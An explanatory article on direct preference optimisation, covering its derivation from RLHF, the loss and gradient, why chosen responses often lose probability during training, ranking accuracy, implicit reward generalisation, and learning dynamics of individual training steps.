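# Why preference optimisation such as DPO improves language models, and what it does to the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses

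## What does preference optimisation train a model to do?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses. The one that a human or automated judge rated higher is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) describe DPO as a standard approach.

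The gains can be large. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that could already follow instructions, and raised its score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 26.0% to 40.3%. The score is the share of prompts on which a judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, picks the tested model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's own, corrected for length. During DPO, the chosen responses often become less likely even as the model improves. Explaining why takes some arithmetic, starting with what the probability of a response means.

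### The probability of a response

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the tokens written so far, the network computes a vector, the hidden embedding, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a product over its tokens, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write as

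$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before the $k$-th.

Such products are tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of that response is about −139. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities because the sum has more negative terms. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others.

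Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change these probabilities. It trains the model to imitate given responses by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so each step makes the tokens of the given response more probable. SFT needs good responses to imitate and does not use bad ones. Rafailov and colleagues note that judgments of which response is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is a major practical reason to learn from comparisons.

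### Where the pairs come from

A preference pair is on-policy when both responses are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy when people or other models wrote them. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a common source of preference pairs, contains 170,000 dialogues that each end in two responses from a language model, with the one a human preferred labelled. These pairs are off-policy when used to train a different model.

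Meng and colleagues approximated on-policy data by sampling five responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, scoring them with a small ranking model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They did this once, before training, so the pairs slowly went out of date as the model changed. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes online DPO, which avoids this problem by generating new pairs from the current model throughout training and using a reward model to select the chosen response.

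### From a hidden reward to the DPO loss

DPO comes out of the mathematics of RLHF, which has two stages after SFT. The opening stage fits a reward model to the preference pairs. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

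$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% probability. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them.

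The other stage uses reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to find a model whose responses earn high reward without straying far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The objective includes this penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because a model optimised for reward alone can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty.

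This problem has an exact solution on paper. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, goes through it line by line. Flip the sign, divide by $\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log t(y \mid x),$$

where $t(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for $y$ multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If $t$ were a probability distribution, this average would itself be a KL divergence, whose minimum is zero, reached when $\pi$ equals $t$. Dividing $t$ by its own sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, makes it a distribution, and the optimal model is

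$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The optimal model scales the reference model's probability for each response according to its reward. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two responses with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal model makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

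Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by reading the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it vanishes when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this cancellation the algebraic reason why DPO needs no explicit reward model. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of language models. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preference gives the DPO loss for one pair, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

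$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The implicit reward of a response, $\hat r(y)$, is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. When DPO starts from the reference model, every implicit reward and every margin is zero, so the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss on a pair then falls only if its margin grows.

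### What one update does

Write $m$ for the margin. The gradient of the loss on one pair, which tells the optimiser how to change the parameters, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[g_c - g_r\big].$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability under the trained model, and $g_r$ is the gradient of the rejected response's. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the first term in the square brackets pushes the chosen response's probability up, as SFT would, and the second pushes the rejected response's probability down. The downward push is called the negative gradient. Both pushes have the same coefficient. Because they act on the same parameters at once, neither is guaranteed to have its intended effect, and the chosen response can end up less likely than it was before training.

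The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is one half at the start of training, 0.88 on a pair whose margin is −2 (the model has the order wrong), 0.12 at a margin of 2 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore contribute little, and Qu and colleagues base their own variant of DPO on this observation. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the model degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, so training still pushes to widen the margin at any finite value.

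The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities appear only in the weight, not in the square brackets. It can therefore shrink an update but not change its direction. The KL penalty in RLHF covers every response the model might write, whereas the DPO loss has no term for any response outside the pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that the loss constrains neither the absolute likelihood of the two responses nor how probability is spread over all other responses.

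A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, even though $\beta$ multiplies the gradient, because $\beta$ also converts changes in log-probability into margin. With a large $\beta$, a small change already produces a large margin, and the weight shrinks early. Practitioners often choose values between 0.03 and 0.1, according to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025). At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. For two responses of 200 tokens, that could mean making each chosen token about 5% more probable and each rejected token about 5% less.

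*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that $\beta$ can fail to restrain the model when people always prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model can match such a preference only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal model then gives the worse response a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Real datasets often contain a single label per pair, which looks like a unanimous preference even when a larger sample of people would have split 80 to 20. In the paper's small simulations with three possible actions, DPO converged on the winning action at every value of $\beta$ tested. Training that stops early or moves in small steps doesn't reach that point, so the learning rate and the number of steps help limit how far a real model moves, a role the derivation assigns to $\beta$.

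### Two related losses

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as the remedy. It gives the model a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target gap is 5, and its loss penalises a model for overshooting it. With two actions, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, DPO's optimum gives the preferred action all the probability, while IPO's optimum at $\beta = 1$ gives it 62%.

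SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, drops the reference model, on the grounds that no reference model takes part when the trained model generates text. It compares average log-probabilities per token, so that length does not decide the comparison, and requires the chosen response to lead by at least $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\Big).$$

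Razin and colleagues group DPO and IPO in a single family, in which the loss on a pair depends on the trained model only through $\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$. SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length but still uses only the difference between them. None of the three losses determines how the probability of either response changes on its own.

### The standard explanation and its rivals

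The standard explanation for why widening this difference improves a model comes from DPO's derivation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that DPO solves the same constrained problem as RLHF, without a separate reward model. On this view, the pairs carry information about a hidden reward, fitting the margin recovers that reward, and the trained model is the one that reinforcement learning on the recovered reward would have found. The match is exact under conditions that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues set out, chiefly that some finite reward function fits the preferences best. They also suspect that RLHF is more robust in practice because its reward models underfit. When a reward model keeps the gaps between rewards finite, the KL penalty can still constrain the trained model.

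Rafailov and colleagues checked the claim in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier for both the preference labels and the final score. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO received the classifier's score directly. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and DPO does not always beat PPO. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on the Helpful and Harmless data, GPT-4 judged PPO the winner 42% of the time and DPO 30%, with the rest ties. It attributes DPO's weakness to coverage, because DPO fits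 only the pairs it has and does poorly when they represent the possible answers badly.

Several rival explanations don't rely on the hidden reward. One is that the model improves because the negative gradient suppresses bad responses it would otherwise have produced. Pan and colleagues argue instead that DPO works mainly by imitation, with the quality of the chosen responses limiting how good the model can become. In their analysis, the optimum is the reference model reweighted by how much more often a response appears as chosen than as rejected. Another possibility is that the model learns from the delta, the difference in quality between the two responses, in which case it could still learn from a pair of mediocre answers. Some of the benefit may also come from training on the model's own outputs. Ren and Sutherland (2025) approach that question in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*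 by tracking how a training step on one example changes the model's predictions on others. They use the same framework to explain why long off-policy DPO runs make even the desired outputs less likely.

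## What does a falling loss say about the two responses?

A fall in the DPO loss on a pair means only that the margin on that pair has grown. The chosen response may have become more or less probable, and the model may still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −100. If training lowers the chosen response to −110 and the rejected one to −130, their implicit rewards are −1 and −3. The margin is then 2, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than before and the rejected one about 10 trillion times less likely. If each response has 200 tokens, the change per token is modest. The geometric mean of the token probabilities falls from 61% to 58% in the chosen response and from 61% to 52% in the rejected one.

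Other outcomes produce exactly the same margin and the same loss:

| Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen response compared with before | More likely response after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 → −95 | −100 → −115 | more likely | chosen |
| −100 → −110 | −100 → −130 | less likely | chosen |
| −150 → −160 | −100 → −130 | less likely | rejected |
| −150 → −125 | −100 → −95 | more likely | rejected |

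A reference model can easily give the chosen response a much lower probability than the rejected one, for instance because the chosen response is longer. This is the case wherever the table begins at −150. The margin measures change from that starting point, so it can be large even while the chosen response remains less likely than the rejected one.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues named the fall of the chosen response likelihood displacement. Let $\theta_0$ be the model's parameters before training on a dataset $D$ of preference pairs and $\theta_1$ the parameters afterwards, and suppose that training reduced the loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

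$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \log \pi_{\theta_1}(y_c \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_c \mid x).$$

The same term applies to a single pair whose chosen response loses probability. The general definition uses an average, so a run can still count as displacement when many chosen responses gain probability. If a chosen response falls while its margin grows, the rejected response must have fallen further.

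Pal and colleagues described the effect in *Smaug* in 2024. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal's group suspected that it came from pairs whose two responses differ by only a few edits. Three papers from April of that year reported it in quite different settings.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sampled two responses per prompt from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and used a reward model to pick the better one. During DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses fell. They then trained a larger model, Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback, a dataset that may pair an answer from GPT-4 with one from GPT-3.5. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses rose and those of the rejected ones fell. They attribute the difference to the larger model and the greater contrast between the responses, but both changed at once,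 so the comparison can't separate their effects. In a toy problem, IPO raised the log-probabilities of the chosen responses and lowered those of the rejected ones when there were few prompts, but with more prompts, both fell.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using Llama-2-70B-Chat, and paired those that reached the right answer with those that did not. Plain DPO made the correct solutions in the training pairs less likely, but accuracy on new problems still rose from 55.6% to 61.8%. When they fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions before DPO, the probability of those solutions fell more steeply and accuracy ended at 60.3%, while SFT on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2%. The correct solutions therefore became less likely both when DPO improved on the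 original model and when it apparently did worse than the fine-tuned one.

The SFT stage also mattered in *From r to Q*, where Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. When SFT came first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the chosen responses' implicit reward stayed above zero.

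Displacement can occur without many prompts, long responses or prior SFT, though each may make it worse. In each run, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one token as the chosen response and one as the rejected. With "Yes" chosen over "No", Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Models without prior SFT behaved similarly.

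### Why some fall is to be expected

Rafailov and colleagues gave a short argument that chosen responses should lose probability after SFT. Sample responses from the reference model and average the log of the ratio between their new and old probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

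The KL divergence here averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over those of the model in training. KL divergence can't be negative in either case, so the average log-ratio over the reference model's responses can't be positive. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each and training moves them to 80% and 20%. The log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, and their average is −0.22. One response gains as much probability as the other loses, but the loss changes the logarithm more.

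Now suppose that the reference model was trained by SFT on the chosen responses and learned their distribution perfectly. It then already gives them the highest average log-probability that any model could, so their average implicit reward must fall if DPO changes the model's distribution at all.

Tajwar and colleagues object that this condition rarely holds. A real network may not reproduce the distribution of its fine-tuning data, and in many pipelines both responses in a pair are samples from the reference model. The inequality then applies to the two responses together. Let $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ be the average changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, over all the pairs the reference model could produce. Their sum is $-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Their difference, $G$, is the average margin divided by $\beta$. It follows that

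$$\Delta_c = \frac{G}{2} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

If the example at the start of this section were typical of all pairs, $G$ would be 20, $\Delta_c$ would be −10 and the KL divergence would be 20. A model that reached the same $G$ with a KL divergence below 10 would have made its chosen responses more likely. Displacement on such data is therefore a sign that the KL divergence is large relative to the margin gained. The formula doesn't have to hold on a small training set, where a model with enough capacity can make the chosen responses it has seen more likely by making others less likely. This is consistent with the toy problem, in which the chosen responses became more likely when there were few prompts.

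The inequality sets an upper bound but no lower bound. A token's probability can hardly rise from 0.99, but nothing in the argument requires it to fall to 0.03. The argument also doesn't identify which responses gain the probability that the pair loses, and Tajwar and colleagues note that these may be good or bad. The size of the fall depends on other factors, including the squeezing effect and how similar the two responses are.

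### Does the model rank the pair correctly?

Preference optimisation might still teach a model which of two responses is better, even as both become less likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$. Reward accuracy, the more common measure, is the share of pairs with a positive margin, which also depends on the reference model. Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy because a deployed model generates text from $\pi_\theta$, not from its ratio to the reference model.

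Most of the open models tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On test pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data, the chat model Zephyr-7B ranked 46.2% correctly after SFT and 46.5% after DPO, while Tulu-2-7B went from 46.7% to 46.1%. Random guessing would give 50%. The raw scores are lower partly because chosen responses are usually longer, and comparing average log-probabilities per token raises all four scores to between 49% and 52%.

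Those models may never have trained on such pairs, so Chen and colleagues' own DPO experiment is more informative. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on the Helpful and Harmless data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When Pythia-2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, it ranked correctly fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

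The arithmetic of the loss explains this. Let $c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$ be the reference model's lead for the rejected response. The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a lead of 50 for the rejected response, the loss on that pair has to fall below 0.007 before the chosen response becomes more probable. That is far below the 0.13 in the worked example. In one pair from the training data, the user has been asking about VPN services, the chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model's lead for the rejected response was about 458, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$. In the trained Pythia models, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05, which is higher than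 the 0.69 at which every pair starts.

Could DPO in principle have done better? Chen and colleagues worked out what its exact optimum would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen response, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

An 80% preference at $\beta = 0.1$ adds 14 to the difference in log-probability, so even a perfect optimiser would not reverse the ranking if the reference model favoured the rejected response by 50. On a dataset with four votes per pair, the formula gave Zephyr-7B an ideal ranking accuracy of 99% at the median of the $\beta$ values tried, against an actual 42%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the formula treats a unanimous vote of four as a 99.9% preference, and four raters would all pick the chosen response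 41% of the time even if only 80% of people preferred it. But the gap would have to be much smaller to make it plausible that these models had reached DPO's optimum.

A good model can still rank a pair wrongly, giving the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. "You're welcome." is a likely string because it is short and there are few ways to say it. Useful advice can be worded in many ways, so each wording is improbable even for a model that gives good advice every time. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and point out that a model could excel at it and still write badly.

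Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia-2.8B with DPO, using GPT-4 to judge its answers to 500 prompts against those of the reference model. Early in training, both measures rose. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss kept falling on both training and test pairs. The answers therefore got worse despite a falling test loss, the usual evidence that a model has learned something general. When the researchers gave the reference model more weight in the loss, the two measures moved together again. They suspect that pushing margins too far from the reference model damages the writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. The experiment covers one dataset and a small model, so it is unknown when the win rate would start to fall in larger models.

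### How well the implicit reward generalises

If DPO recovers a hidden reward, the margin should also sort good responses from bad ones outside the training data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this against the explicit reward models used in RLHF. Both kinds start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. An explicit reward model multiplies the hidden embedding of the finished response by a vector of learned weights to produce a score. The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the response's tokens. The researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters each way and measured how often the chosen response received the higher reward:

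| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
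| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward carries over to new chat pairs, but less well than the explicit one, and in mathematics a change of form reduced its accuracy almost to chance. In a smaller experiment, models learned to prefer four handwritten statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit reward was right every time and the implicit reward about 2% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so widening the margin on the original wording had reversed the order of responses with the same meaning.

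Razin and colleagues trace the difference to what each update changes. If the hidden embeddings stay fixed, an update to an explicit reward model raises the score of any response whose embedding is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Embeddings largely reflect meaning, so paraphrases of the chosen response also tend to score higher. An update to the implicit reward raises the probabilities of particular tokens, partly by lowering those of alternatives in the same position, which are often the words a paraphrase would use. In the simplest case, with fixed embeddings and one-token responses, they proved that the difference in implicit reward between two tokens absent from training never changes, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%.

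Token dependence doesn't explain every result in the table. Implicit rewards trained on chat did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code, and the researchers leave the reason as an open question.

Even an accurate implicit reward does not guarantee good output. The same researchers trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the prompt describes a graph and the chosen response is a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. On unseen graphs, the implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward did. But the model never produced a valid route when it had to write one itself. This can happen even when the margin is wide, because a route that starts with a probability of $10^{-30}$ will still almost never be generated after becoming 500 million times as likely.

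### How much of the standard explanation survives?

A fall in the probability of chosen responses is consistent with the idea that DPO works by recovering a hidden reward. At the exact optimum, the implicit reward of a response is $r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$. A chosen response therefore gains probability relative to the reference model only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is a kind of average reward over everything the reference model might write, weighted towards the best answers. If both responses in a pair score below this average, the chosen one should become less likely too.

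Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model spreads its probability equally over three responses with rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The preference pair contains the responses with rewards of 1 and 0. The optimal model gives the best response 84%, the chosen one 11% and the rejected one 4%, so the chosen response falls from 33% to 11% and the margin is 1, which equals the true gap in reward. But a model that gives the chosen response 73%, the rejected one 27% and the best one 0% has the same margin, so the loss on this pair is the same for both models. Only other pairs, or generalisation from other prompts, could lead training to the better model, and the implicit reward generalises unreliably when the wording changes.

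The derivation describes an optimum that real training runs do not reach, and we can tell little from the loss about which of many possible models a run has produced. A weaker version of the explanation holds up, because margins carry some information about unseen pairs, and a better fit tends to come with better answers while the model stays close to the reference. But that correlation broke down in Chen and colleagues' longer runs. The gain has to come from how updates on the pairs change the responses the model later writes, which are almost never the ones in the pairs.

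## How does one training step change responses it was not trained on?

Ren and Sutherland study how a model's prediction on an observed example, $x_o$, changes after one step of gradient descent on another example, $x_u$. When the step is small, the change is close to the product of the model's current prediction on $x_o$, the similarity between the two examples as the model represents them, and the error that the loss assigns to $x_u$.

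### Deriving the three factors

Take a network that reads handwritten digits. It turns an image $x$ into ten logits $z(x)$, one per label, with softmax probabilities $\pi(x)$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta = -\eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_u)$, and if the step is small, the log-probabilities on the observed image change almost in proportion:

$$\Delta \log \pi(x_o) \approx \nabla_\theta \log \pi(x_o)\, \Delta\theta.$$

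The parameters affect both the prediction and the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule splits each gradient in two. Collecting the pieces gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(x_o) = -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u) + O(\eta^2), \qquad K(x_o,x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\, \nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top.$$

The residual $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of the trained example. For the usual cross-entropy loss, it is $\pi(x_u) - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 at the correct label and zeros elsewhere. If the image shows a 4 and the network gives label "4" a probability of 60% and label "9" a probability of 30%, the residual is −0.4 for "4" and +0.3 for "9". The minus sign in the formula reverses these signs, so the training step pushes "4" up and "9" down. Once the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the residual is close to zero and further training on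 that image changes very little.

The empirical neural tangent kernel $K$ transfers this push to the observed example. Its entries are inner products between the gradients of the two examples' logits, and they are large when the same change in parameters would move both sets of logits in the same way.

The last factor, $A(x_o) = I - \mathbf{1}\pi(x_o)^\top$, converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. So a label can lose probability even though its own logit does not change, if the logits of more likely labels have risen.

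Suppose the observed image is a 9 that the network labels "9" with 75% probability and "4" with 20%. If the kernel acts as a single positive number, and that number times the learning rate is 0.5, one training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" on the image of the 9 from 20% to about 26%. If the images were so different that the kernel was fifty times smaller, the probability would rise only to 20.1%.

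Ren and Sutherland observed the accumulated effect when they trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on the MNIST digits. Learning 4s raised the probability of "4" on images of 9s, and vice versa. The same happened with 3s and 5s, and with 5s and 8s.

### From digits to whole responses

In a language model, each prediction also depends on the earlier tokens. SFT and DPO both compute these predictions by teacher forcing, which means that the model receives the actual earlier tokens of the given response instead of its own guesses. The prompt and the response, written together as $\chi$, then act as one input with a separate prediction at every position. The change in the prediction at position $j$ of an observed response adds up contributions from every position $k$ of the trained one:

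$$\Delta \log \pi_j(\chi_o) \approx -\eta\, A_j(\chi_o) \sum_k K_{jk}(\chi_o, \chi_u)\, G_k(\chi_u).$$

The kernel now compares responses as well as prompts, so the formula covers how learning one answer changes the probability of a different answer to the same question. In SFT, the residual at each position is the model's predicted distribution minus the given token, as with the digits. This produces a single push, which raises the probability of the response being imitated.

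DPO replaces the sum with a difference between two sums, one over the chosen response and one over the rejected response. With $m$ for the margin, their residuals are

$$G_c = \beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big(\pi(\chi_c) - e_{y_c}\big), \qquad G_r = \beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big(\pi(\chi_r) - e_{y_r}\big).$$

The formula subtracts the rejected response's sum, so the rejected response's push is downward. Both pushes are multiplied by $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. IPO's residuals point in the same directions, but their common factor depends on how far the model's gap is from the target gap and changes sign if the model's gap exceeds the target.

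As training makes a chosen token more likely, its error shrinks, so the upward push fades even without the shared factor. Only the shared factor weakens the downward push on a rejected token, because that token's error grows as it becomes less likely.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) helps explain what counts as similar by splitting the kernel into two parts. One part is the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the two positions. The other reflects how the parameters below the output layer change those embeddings. Embeddings from different examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones). Tomihari proves that when these inner products are never negative, the embedding part of an upward push favours the trained token over every other token in any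 context. Some of the push should therefore spill over to almost any text, and finer distinctions have to come from the other part of the kernel.

### Fourteen kinds of response

Ren and Sutherland tested the framework by tracking responses that the models never trained on. They drew 5,000 training pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data and another 5,000 from UltraFeedback. They trained Pythia models at four sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's open Qwen1.5 models at 0.5 and 1.8 billion. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared 14 kinds of response and measured their average log-probabilities every 25 updates.

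Some of the responses were variants of the chosen or rejected response. ChatGPT wrote one version that kept the meaning but changed the words, and another that kept the format but changed the meaning. Others were unrelated to the prompt, such as the chosen answer to another question or a sentence about a purple cat dancing under the stars. The rest were words in random order.

| Tracked response | During SFT on chosen responses | During DPO |
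|---|---|---|
| Chosen | rises throughout | falls more slowly than its rephrases, sometimes after an early rise |
| ChatGPT rephrases of the chosen | rise slightly, then fall | fall more slowly than rephrases of the rejected |
| Rejected | rises slightly, then falls | falls faster than its rephrases |
| Chosen answer to another training prompt | keeps rising, but less than the chosen response | falls |
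| Random English sentence | rises slightly, then falls | falls |
| Shuffled words | fall throughout | fall |

### Why similar responses rise and then fall under SFT

Training on the chosen response also raises the probability of similar text through the kernel, and at first this includes even irrelevant English sentences. As the chosen response becomes likely, its residual shrinks and this effect weakens. Raising the chosen response's probability also takes probability away from other responses, and this loss eventually outweighs the gain from similarity.

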